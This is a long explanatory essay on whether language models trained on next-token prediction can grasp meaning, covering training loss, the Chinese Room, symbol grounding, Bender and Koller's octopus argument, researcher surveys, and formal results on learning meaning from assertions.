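# Can a System Trained Only to Predict Text Come to Grasp Meaning?

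## Next-word prediction, form and meaning

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. They can answer questions, translate and write software, and their training begins with predicting the next word in documents that people wrote. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such training can give a system a grasp of what words mean. Some hold that a program trained only on text can learn how words pattern but nothing about what they stand for. Others think that text contains enough information about the world, or about the relations among words, for a system to learn meaning as well. The answer also bears on a claim in AI safety that a system trained for one narrow purpose could develop motives that extend well beyond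 it.

### How a model learns to predict

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and that some current vocabularies have more than 200,000. The model is a neural network, a layered calculation with many adjustable values called weights (GPT-3 had 175 billion). Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and successive layers revise that list based on the surrounding tokens. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

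Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

where q(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that really followed and 0 for all the others. Every term but one drops out, so the penalty is simply minus the log of the probability given to the true token.

In the passage "The ice cube in the hot pan ...", the next word might be "melted", which we can treat as a single token. The penalty, measured in bits by using base-2 logarithms, is 1 bit if the model gave "melted" a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. If the model gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability, the penalty would be 15.6 bits. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the cycle repeats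 across text that may run to trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match what people actually write, whether or not what they write is true. Suppose writers continue the ice-cube passage with "melted" 80% of the time and "sizzled" 20% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.72 bits, while an overconfident model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 averages 1.34 bits.

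The penalty also depends only on the probability, not on how the network arrived at it. A network might give "melted" a probability of 0.9 because the word often appears near "ice" and "hot", or because some inner state tracks what heat does to ice. The loss is the same in both cases. Much of the dispute about meaning is over which of these happens inside large networks, and whether the difference matters.

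### Two senses of "narrow"

Next-token prediction is a narrow objective because it scores only one kind of output, but language models are trained on very broad data. A network that forecasts a single thermometer's next reading has a similar objective, though it learns only from temperatures. Language models learn from documents that cover nearly everything people write about, including case law, recipes, bereavement and plumbing. The next token in a medical note can depend on a drug's side effects, and the next token in the minutes of a meeting can depend on who outranks whom.

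People who conflate these two facts tend to make one of two mistakes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one of these, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that because pretraining minimises prediction error, the model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. This inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but that criterion doesn't fully describe the eyes it produced.

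Broad training data does not prove that a model has learned broadly. A network can score well on a subject by memorising passages or exploiting shallow regularities, and Millière and Buckner give both as reasons to distrust impressive test results. Researchers cannot determine what a network has learned from its training objective and data alone, so they have to examine the trained network.

### What follows prediction

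Pretraining is training on next-token prediction over a large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on a curated set of prompts with good responses, then adjust it again using people's rankings of its answers. For this second step, they commonly train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to adjust the language model. They also reward the language model for completing tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes its tests.

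Text is no longer the only input either. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" for systems that process images, computer code and tool commands as well as natural language. "Text-only" therefore describes some older models, a stage in the training of some newer ones, or an imagined system in a thought experiment, but not the leading chatbots of 2026.

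Current chatbots are trained on images and human feedback as well as text. A proof that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone would therefore leave open whether these chatbots have learned some. Nor would a chatbot that plainly understood its users show that predicting text had been enough.

### Three things that "meaning" can stand for

Linguists call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on paper, sounds, or bytes in a file. Everyone agrees that a text-only model has access to form. The dispute is over meaning, a word that covers at least three different things.

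*Reference* is the relation between an expression and what it is about. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) reports that asking students for the meaning of "red" always stumps them. They offer wavelengths and colour codes, but a child can pick out red things without knowing either. According to Kennington, the word refers to things in the world, and people learn its meaning by experiencing things that others call red.

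*Conceptual role* is the part of a word's meaning that consists of its relations to other words and the inferences it allows. Anyone who knows that a shirt is red can infer that it is coloured and that it is not green all over. Some terms seem to have little meaning beyond this role. People understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine", for example, even though no such machine exists for it to refer to.

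*Communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to get across. "Is there any coconut left?", asked at a table, is usually a request for coconut, although the dictionary definitions of its words don't make it one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes intent as a very high bar for meaningful speech and argues that chatbots do not meet it. One reason it gives is that reward models track the pooled preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the person in the conversation. However, a system might be able to work out other people's intentions without having any of its own.

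The three do not always occur together, as three examples involving coconuts show. A woman in a cold inland town may have read a great deal about coconuts but never seen one, even in a picture. She knows that they grow on palms, hold a drinkable liquid and take a tool to open. The word has a rich conceptual role for her, but she might not recognize a coconut in its green husk. A sorting machine at a packing plant has a camera that triggers a signal when a coconut goes by but not when a stone does. The signal tracks coconuts, but it only opens a gate and has no connection to food, palms or thirst. A traveller at a market stall repeats a word that the last customer used, hoping to get whatever she got. His intent is clear, but he has no idea what the word refers to or what follows from it.

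A text-only model looks most like the woman in the inland town, except that it starts with no words already connected to things by experience. She has handled other fruit and knows from experience what "hard", "round" and "heavy" describe, so she can use those words to build an idea of a coconut. (Philosophers disagree about whether her word refers to coconuts regardless, through the people who wrote her books.)

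*Grounding* is whatever connects symbols or inner states to the world so that their meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. A road map stands for a region because people read it that way, whereas the mercury in a thermometer rises with the heat whether or not anybody is looking. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem of grounding in 1990 by imagining someone who looks up a word in an unfamiliar language, using a dictionary written entirely in that language, and finds only more words to look up. Grounding is what makes reference possible, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Philosophers distinguish five kinds of grounding, and the debate over a model's words mostly concerns the referential kind.

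Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, separates an engineering worry about grounding from a philosophical one. The engineering worry is about something a system visibly cannot do, and it would remain whatever theory of language one held. The philosophical worry persists even when the system performs flawlessly. Gubelmann holds that it arises only for people who already assume that words get their meaning by being matched to things, and that it disappears if meaning lies in the shared norms for using words correctly.

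Much confusion in the debate comes from writers who answer a question about one kind of meaning with evidence about another. The best-known sceptical paper can be read in two ways. In it, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and illustrated the point with an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) presents "meaning" in their argument as a relation between form and communicative intent, while Gubelmann presents it as a mapping from words onto things. A reply that refutes the argument on one reading may not refute it on the other.

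### The distributional hypothesis

The case for learning meaning from text is older than neural language models. In the 1950s, the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, that is, in the contexts where a word occurs. "Oculist" occurs in nearly the same contexts as "eye-doctor" but in different ones from "lawyer." The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea in 1957 as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." This is the distributional hypothesis, and next-token prediction applies it on a huge scale, since a text-only model can learn nothing about "coconut" except the contexts where the word occurs.

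Hardly anyone disputes the weak version of the distributional hypothesis, that a word's distribution is good evidence about its meaning. The strong version is that distribution fixes meaning, or even that meaning consists in it. Opposites are an awkward case for any simple form of the strong version, because "hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts (soup, weather, taps) but mean contrary things. A learner would need finer distinctions than overall similarity of context to tell them apart. The hypothesis fits meaning as conceptual role far better than meaning as reference, since the contexts it describes consist of other words.

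### A divided field

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on language technology in May and June 2022. They based their results on 327 researchers with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% when the statement was about a model with access to other kinds of data, such as images or sensor readings. Only 36% agreed that one can "in principle, evaluate the degree to which a model understands natural language" from its scores on text-only tests.

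The survey's statements concern what some possible model could do, not what any 2022 model did. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two respondents who agreed about every fact could still answer differently if one had conceptual role in mind and the other communicative intent. Agreement with the text-only statement also varied by region, from 61% of respondents in the United States to 31% in Europe. Americans were overrepresented in the sample, so the near-even split may overstate agreement.

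A newer survey gives some evidence of more acceptance. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in several fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. Only 36% ticked language understanding as lacking in current systems such as ChatGPT, which Højer and colleagues take as a change since 2022. But they surveyed a different population and asked about existing chatbots, which had gone through post-training, rather than text-only models. Leaving the box unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks these systems understand language, since 47% did not tick embodiment as lacking even though ChatGPT has no body.

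The disagreement is partly between disciplines. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Knowing something is not the same as understanding a word, but the gap suggests that the two groups judge language models by different standards.

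Linguists also remain divided. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, argues that it is now hard to deny that frontier models have some understanding of language, even if they understand it differently from people. It says the models have mastered normal usage, but denies that they explain how human language works as well as linguistic theory does.

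## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Sceptics have made their case mainly through three imagined situations: a man in a locked room (1980), a learner with nothing but a dictionary (1990) and an octopus on a telegraph cable (2020). These support different conclusions, though people often treat them as one argument. The philosopher John Searle meant his locked room to rule out understanding in any computer program, however it got its rules. Harnad's dictionary is about symbols that connect only to other symbols. Bender and Koller's octopus is about what a system can learn from one kind of data.

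### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves that out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it.

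Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands the English stories, but he answers the Chinese questions only by matching shapes.

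The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also concluded more generally that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) is never enough for semantics (what the symbols are about). He accepted that machines can think. In his view, brains are machines, and they think because of their particular causal powers, which some other material might turn out to share. He denied only that something could understand purely because it runs the right program.

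The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

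That answer assumes that whatever goes on in the man's head belongs to him. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block have argued that the memorised program would be more like a second person in the same head. Cole imagines people asking questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't be about the man, and his memories and opinions will play no part in producing them. His ignorance of Chinese is therefore poor evidence about whether anything in his head understands it.

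Searle thought that such replies beg the question, because the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that the same reasoning would imply that stomachs understand, since a stomach can also be described as processing information. He seems right that his critics offer no independent evidence of a second understander. But his own argument shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese. To extend this to everything running in the man's head, Searle needs the further claim that no understanding could go on there without the man knowing about it, and he gives little argument for that claim.

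Supporters of the robot reply concede more, granting that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can learn about hamburgers much as a child does. Searle pointed out that this already gives up the idea that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head may just be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, so the example doesn't show that every link would fail.

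Searle's argument has little to do with text. A language model with a robot body and years of practice would still be running a program, and by Searle's reasoning that program would give it no understanding, with or without the body. Anyone who thinks that text is the problem, and that images or a body would help, therefore needs a different argument. It also doesn't obviously matter that a neural network learns its weights, whereas Schank's programs followed rules that people wrote. Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that brain-like networks escape the argument, but a man with enough time could do a network's multiplications by hand. Searle gave a similar reply about a simulated brain, in which the man opens and closes water valves that stand in for neurons.

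### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and traced the fault to symbols that connect only to other symbols. He gave the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the difficult version, an adult must learn it as a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something very similar, but they can draw on a language they already speak and on their knowledge of the world. In the impossible version, the learner must acquire Chinese as a *first* language, which is roughly the position a text-only model starts from.

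Harnad argued that the obvious remedy, connecting the symbols to the world, leaves nearly all of the work unspecified. To use "horse" for horses, a system has to tell them from mules and donkeys, whatever their position, and a system that could do this for every word would hardly need the dictionary. He proposed building meaning from the bottom up. Sensory copies of things let a system judge how alike two of them are. Learned feature detectors then reduce the copies to the features that reliably mark out a category, and the category gets a name. After that, the system can learn new words from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "striped horse" without having seen a zebra.

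A learner may need to acquire only a few words in this laborious way. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) treats a dictionary as a network, with a link from each defining word to the word it helps define, and looks for the smallest set of words that could define all the others. That set is about 1% of the dictionary, or some 500 words out of 50,000. A learner who knew those words from experience could, in principle, learn the rest by reading. So Harnad's example supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to, namely that a learner needs some grounded words, though perhaps very few, before it can learn others from text.

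It is also unclear whether a language model is the kind of system Harnad had in mind. He defined a symbol system as one that combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules, and he held that neural networks don't qualify because their patterns of connections don't break apart and recombine according to a formal syntax. A language model takes in and produces arbitrary tokens, but it uses a neural network to compute its output. Harnad expected networks to help with grounding by learning to pick out categories from sensory input. A text-only network has no such input, so it may still have the grounding problem even if it falls outside his definition of a symbol system.

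ChatGPT's abilities surprised Harnad (2024). In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, he suggested that language at very large scale has regularities of its own that help a model do better than people expected. He still held that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, which connects words, through sensing and acting, to the things they refer to.

### The octopus and the Java programs

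Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), turned the worry into a claim about training. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding is the process of getting from e back to i. The same expression can go with several intents, as "Is there any coconut left?" does when a diner asks for some and when a shopkeeper checks the stock.

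Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, which stay constant across contexts. A listener who knows the language gets from e to a conventional meaning s, then infers i from s, the situation, and guesses about the speaker. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

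These two relations help explain why later writers have summarised the paper so differently. M links words to intents, while C has to link them to the world, for instance by letting people test whether a sentence is true. Bender and Koller deny that a system can learn either relation from text alone.

Their octopus, O, lives on the sea floor between two islands. A and B, both English speakers, are on separate islands and chat by telegraph. O taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and it gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk well because that requires only coherent text.

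Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O has seen the words "coconut" and "rope" but has never encountered the objects, so it can't try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent when A talked about similar-sounding things. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. O can't help, and A would realize that she wasn't talking to B if she survived long enough.

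Solving the bear problem takes inventiveness as well as a grasp of words, so Bender and Koller add a simpler case. A model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but it gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Testers then ask it to run a program and report the result. For Bender and Koller, the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they see nothing in the data that would reveal it. They call the test ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is their point. In a companion case, a model gets English text and photographs, with nothing linking the two, and testers ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

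They also appeal to child development. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers picked up a new word from a person who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but much weaker evidence about a learner that reads trillions of words. They can also hardly show that pictures are what a text-only learner is missing, since television has pictures and the children still did not learn from it.

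### The argument in steps

The reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, either speakers' intents or conventional meanings that people can check against the world.
2. A system can learn such a relation only if its training data contain a signal about both sides.
3. Text contains only the expressions.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.
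5. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, and nobody can answer them reliably from memorised patterns, without a grasp of meaning.
6. So a system that learns only from text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Steps 1 to 4 make the conceptual claim that the thing to be learned is different in kind from anything in the data. In steps 5 and 6, Bender and Koller add a prediction about behaviour, that the imitation will break down. Searle instead assumed that the man's answers would be perfect and denied that this mattered.

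The prediction is hard to refute because it requires only that *some* test exist which the system would fail, so passing any particular test does not refute it. The computer scientist Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey of language researchers, makes this point in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). His cautionary example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles whose designers meant them to require common sense. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what would follow if a statistical system passed. She answered that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90% while failing other checks of understanding, so her caution was reasonable. But if a sceptic gives that answer every time a system passes a test, no evidence can count against the prediction.

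Bender and Koller come close to this when they discuss translation. By 2020, researchers had built translation systems that learned from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller admit that such systems would seem to contradict their conclusion if they ever matched ordinary ones. They suggest concluding instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is consistent, but it means accurate translation could no longer count as evidence against their conclusion.

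### GPT-2 and the bear

Bender and Koller also tested one real model. In December 2019 they gave GPT-2 the bear problem. When the prompt was only a cry for help, GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist starts to give advice. In one continuation the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another it was to place the sticks over one's head. When they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", four of the five continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They judged that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and argued that they were beyond "any pure LM".

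That last judgement proved wrong almost at once. GPT-3, which also learned only from text, appeared in 2020. The blogger Gwern Branwen found that it got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

Julian Michael thinks that neither model's performance settles much. GPT-2 was a base model, with no training in giving true or helpful answers. He cites an experiment on BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in missing words. For the blank in "A robin is not a ___", its top two predictions were "robin" and "bird". These predictions don't show that BERT lacked information about what "not" means, because predicting likely words may not require using that information. People write "pigs fly" more readily than "pigs walk", so a good predictor will rate "fly" as more likely after "pigs". Official advice on bears was almost certainly in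 GPT-3's training data, so GPT-3 may have reproduced an answer that the person on the island would have had to invent.

Chatbots in 2026 don't need such help with the prompt. They do the sum, suggest improvements to a coconut catapult and give usable advice about a bear. However, they have learned from more than text, and Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. Older text-only models are therefore better evidence against their claim. GPT-3's arithmetic is a small but clear example of an ability the argument was supposed to rule out.

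### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender and several co-authors called large language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which became the best-known slogan of the sceptical view. Van Duijn and colleagues take the phrase to mean systems that join linguistic forms together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. The slogan is harsher than the conclusion of the octopus paper, where Bender and Koller grant that models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in applications.

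The slogan fairly describes the training objective, but concluding from this that the trained network does nothing more repeats the redescription fallacy. *Understanding AI* (2024) rejects the slogan, arguing that large bodies of text partly mirror the world and that models that learn from them understand language in at least an elementary sense.

### Recovering what the data leave out

The main reply to Bender and Koller is an objection to step 2. Something can be inferred from its effects on the data even if the data doesn't label it.

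Suppose a woman keeps a diary that records only whether she walked to work or took the bus. The entries come in runs, several days of walking and then several of riding, because she takes the bus when it rains. From the entries alone, a statistician can fit a model with two hidden states and estimate how long each tends to last and how likely she is to walk during it. The entries don't show which state is rain, but one yes-or-no answer, a single bit of information, would settle that. With ten hidden states, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match states to names. Picking out the right one takes about 22 bits, far less than it takes to learn how the ten states behave.

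Michael uses hidden-state models of this kind to make the point, and suggests comparing the information a system gets from text with the information it needs for the final matching. He also notes a weakness in the analogy. The statistician started with the strong assumption that a few hidden states lay behind the diary. A learner without suitable assumptions might find some other pattern that fits the entries equally well.

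In his main example, the octopus learns about colour. From the cable alone, O works out where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what light, warm or saturated colours look like. Then it comes ashore, and A shows it the two ends of each scale. O can now pick out lavender things without ever having been shown one. Michael says O learned the word "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land".

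Bender partly accepted this in an online discussion of the paper. She said that the patterns in language hold a lot of information, and that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine the two "to get a long ways". That fits the finding about dictionaries, where knowing 1% of the words could be enough to learn the rest. It also considerably weakens the conclusion, from "a system cannot learn meaning from text" to "a system cannot learn *all* of meaning from text", and the part it cannot learn might be small.

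In the Java case, the toehold may already be in the data. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. A test might contain `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`, which checks that the function `square` returns 49 when its input is 7. A model that has read as far as the comma must predict "49", and a reliable way to do that is to work out what the function returns. Bender and Koller acknowledge such tests but count them as partial grounding, on the condition that a developer has equipped the learner to recognise and interpret them. Michael doubts that any special equipment is necessary, since the tests are easy to spot and predicting their contents is simply part of predicting code. (Later theorems address how much a learner can recover from assertions like these.)

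The same may be true of intents, even though they are central to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. A transcript doesn't label "Is there any coconut left?" as a request, but the next lines may be "Here you go" and "Thanks", which suggest that it was one. If the answer is "Yes, two boxes", the question was probably a stock check. Novels often state what a character wanted. A text-only learner never observes an intent directly, but people also have to infer one another's intentions from words, actions and circumstances, and text contains reports of all three. The sceptic can reply that people begin with intentions of their own to use as a guide, and a text-only model may have nothing comparable.

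The linguist Christopher Potts is also more hopeful than Bender and Koller. According to Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he raised the possibility of understanding in language models in an October 2020 blog post, and he has since said that models seem to be learning a mapping from linguistic forms to human concepts. He adds that this won't necessarily make them more trustworthy, any more than grasping meaning makes people trustworthy.

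A learner can recover only so much this way. Michael points out that O can only listen. It can't pull a rope to see what happens, and if the conversations are consistently slanted, it may be unable to separate the slant from the facts. For instance, programmers choose which cases to test, so a model might learn their habits instead of the rules of Java. True statements also aren't marked as true. They overlap heavily with what encyclopedias report and what people commonly believe, and predicting text well doesn't obviously require a model to distinguish among the three.

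Even if O perfectly reconstructed how colour words relate to one another, it would still have to match them to colours, and before coming ashore it could not point to anything lavender. Someone who thinks of meaning as conceptual role can say that O already knows most of what "lavender" means. If meaning is reference, the answer depends on whether O's word refers to that colour before anyone shows O an example, perhaps because the islanders' word already did.

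## What text reveals about meaning: theorems and their limits

Julian Michael's reply to Bender and Koller depends on how much indirect evidence about meaning text contains, which can't be measured with thought experiments about an octopus. Since 2021, several researchers have instead tried to prove what an ideal learner, with unlimited data or unlimited computing time, could recover from text. Their conclusions differ mainly because their proofs rest on different assumptions about who wrote the text and what counts as recovering its meaning.

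### Learning from assertions

The first results grew out of the argument over unit tests, such as the line asserting that `square(7)` equals 49. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what a learner could work out from an unlimited supply of such assertions. They imagined an "oracle" that answers only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so a large body of code contains some of the oracle's answers. The oracle provides more than real code does, though, because the learner can choose what to ask.

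A learner succeeds, on their definition, if it can *emulate* meaning. A program μ, which may consult the oracle, turns each expression e into a representation μ(e). A second program δ, which may not consult it, takes two representations and a context κ and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. If ⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the value of e in context κ, then emulation requires that

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers "yes"

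for every context and every pair of expressions that can occur in it. The same two programs must also work for every language in some class, because the learner doesn't know in advance which one it faces.

The first theorem covers languages that are "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Simple arithmetic is like this, since 2+6 is 8 whether it stands alone or comes before +4. The proof describes a learner that would succeed. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent "2+2", it goes down the list and queries the oracle to check whether each string has the same value. It stops at the first match, "4", and records that string's position in the list. For "1+3" it stops at the same place. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same position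 exactly when they have the same value, so δ only has to check whether two numbers match.

This learner would be extremely slow, but it shows that assertions can be enough to learn which expressions are equal. The learner ends up with positions in a list of strings, sorted so that equal expressions go together, and nothing connects "4" to four apples. Merrill and his co-authors accept that if meaning is picking out things in the world, a text-only system plainly lacks it. They asked whether such a system could recover the relations among expressions, which is closer to conceptual role.

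### When values depend on context

Few programming languages are transparent. A variable called `x` can be 3 in one function and 70 in another, much as "she" refers to different people in different conversations. For their second theorem, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages from Python. Each has a built-in constant M, which is either some whole number or infinity, and the languages differ only in its value. A typical program, with any whole number in place of the 5, is:

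```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

The learner has to tell whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`, which it does whenever the number in the program is less than M.

Suppose M is infinite. The oracle then answers "yes" for every number the learner tries, and at some point the learner has to stop asking. Say it has tried 5, 80 and 1,000. It would have received the same three answers if M were 1,001, so it forms the same representations and δ gives the same verdict in both cases. But in a program containing the number 1,001, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The verdict must therefore be wrong for one of the two languages, and if the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises with a larger number.

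Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. Anyone who knows it can run every program in the language, but nobody can be sure of finding it from assertions. They point out that the argument would also apply to an oracle that revealed speakers' intents instead of the values of expressions. They conclude that assertions in code don't necessarily provide enough information to emulate understanding. They expect natural language to be harder still, though they don't prove it.

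The proof is sound, but it assumes an infinite range of possibilities and allows no errors. If no program could contain a number above a million, the learner could find everything it needed to know about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues mention this bounded case. They also note that their definition allows no errors, whereas people can understand a language and still make mistakes in it.

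The argument also applies to human learners, who have senses. An experienced programmer who could ask only the questions the oracle answers would get stuck at the same point. In practice she would look M up in the documentation, which is also text. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn from assertions of equality, but text contains much more than those.

### The contrast in trained networks

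Even where an ideal learner would succeed, gradient descent might not find the solution. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, using an artificial language whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". They trained two networks from scratch on strings such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), whose two sides have the same value. One network used GPT-2's architecture and predicted the next token, and the other used the architecture of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and filled in missing tokens. T and F never stood alone as sentences, so no training string directly stated whether a sentence was true.

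The researchers then froze the networks and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's inner states. Here the property was whether two unfamiliar sentences had the same value, and guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the experiment with an altered language, in which another part of the sentence could flip the value of a symbol. They used both a simple probe and a more flexible one that could use every position in the sentence.

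| Network and probe | Fixed values | Context-dependent values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 design, flexible probe | 100% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa design, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa design, flexible probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |

Probes on untrained networks scored about 50% throughout, so the probes were not working out the logic by themselves. The network with GPT-2's design had learned something very close to which sentences are equivalent, purely by predicting symbols. Its accuracy fell when values depended on context. (The 82.5% is an average over five runs, one of which failed completely. The other four averaged about 90%.)

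That drop is in the direction the theorems suggest, but it isn't an instance of the impossibility result, which concerns an infinite family of languages with a hidden constant. The altered language was a single language with two possible values, and Wu and colleagues note that a language can lack transparency and still be learnable. The drop does show that context made the task harder for these networks. RoBERTa did badly on the probe even with the transparent language, but when the researchers had it predict the value of a single sentence directly, it was right 95% of the time. A poor probe result can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that the probe can't extract it.

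Success also depended on which strings the training data included. When the researchers drew pairs at random, the GPT-2-style network scored 50.5%. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when they added a=a and b=b for every string a=b, and to 98.8% when they added b=a as well. The theorem assumes the learner knows that the oracle reports whether two expressions have the same value. A network trained only on strings has to learn what "=" means too, and this one apparently needed examples of how equality behaves.

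Wu and colleagues also examined an English case of context-dependence, called referential opacity. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a novel without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although both names refer to the same man. The largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT represented referential opacity poorly. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones.

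### What truthful speakers give away

People do more with language than assert that two things are equal. They choose what to say based on what they believe and what they have already said. After "She has two sons", a writer is unlikely to add "She has no children", which would contradict it, or "She has a child", which would add no information. "One is a dentist" would be much more natural. A reader who knew only how often each sentence followed the first would have some evidence about how their meanings are related.

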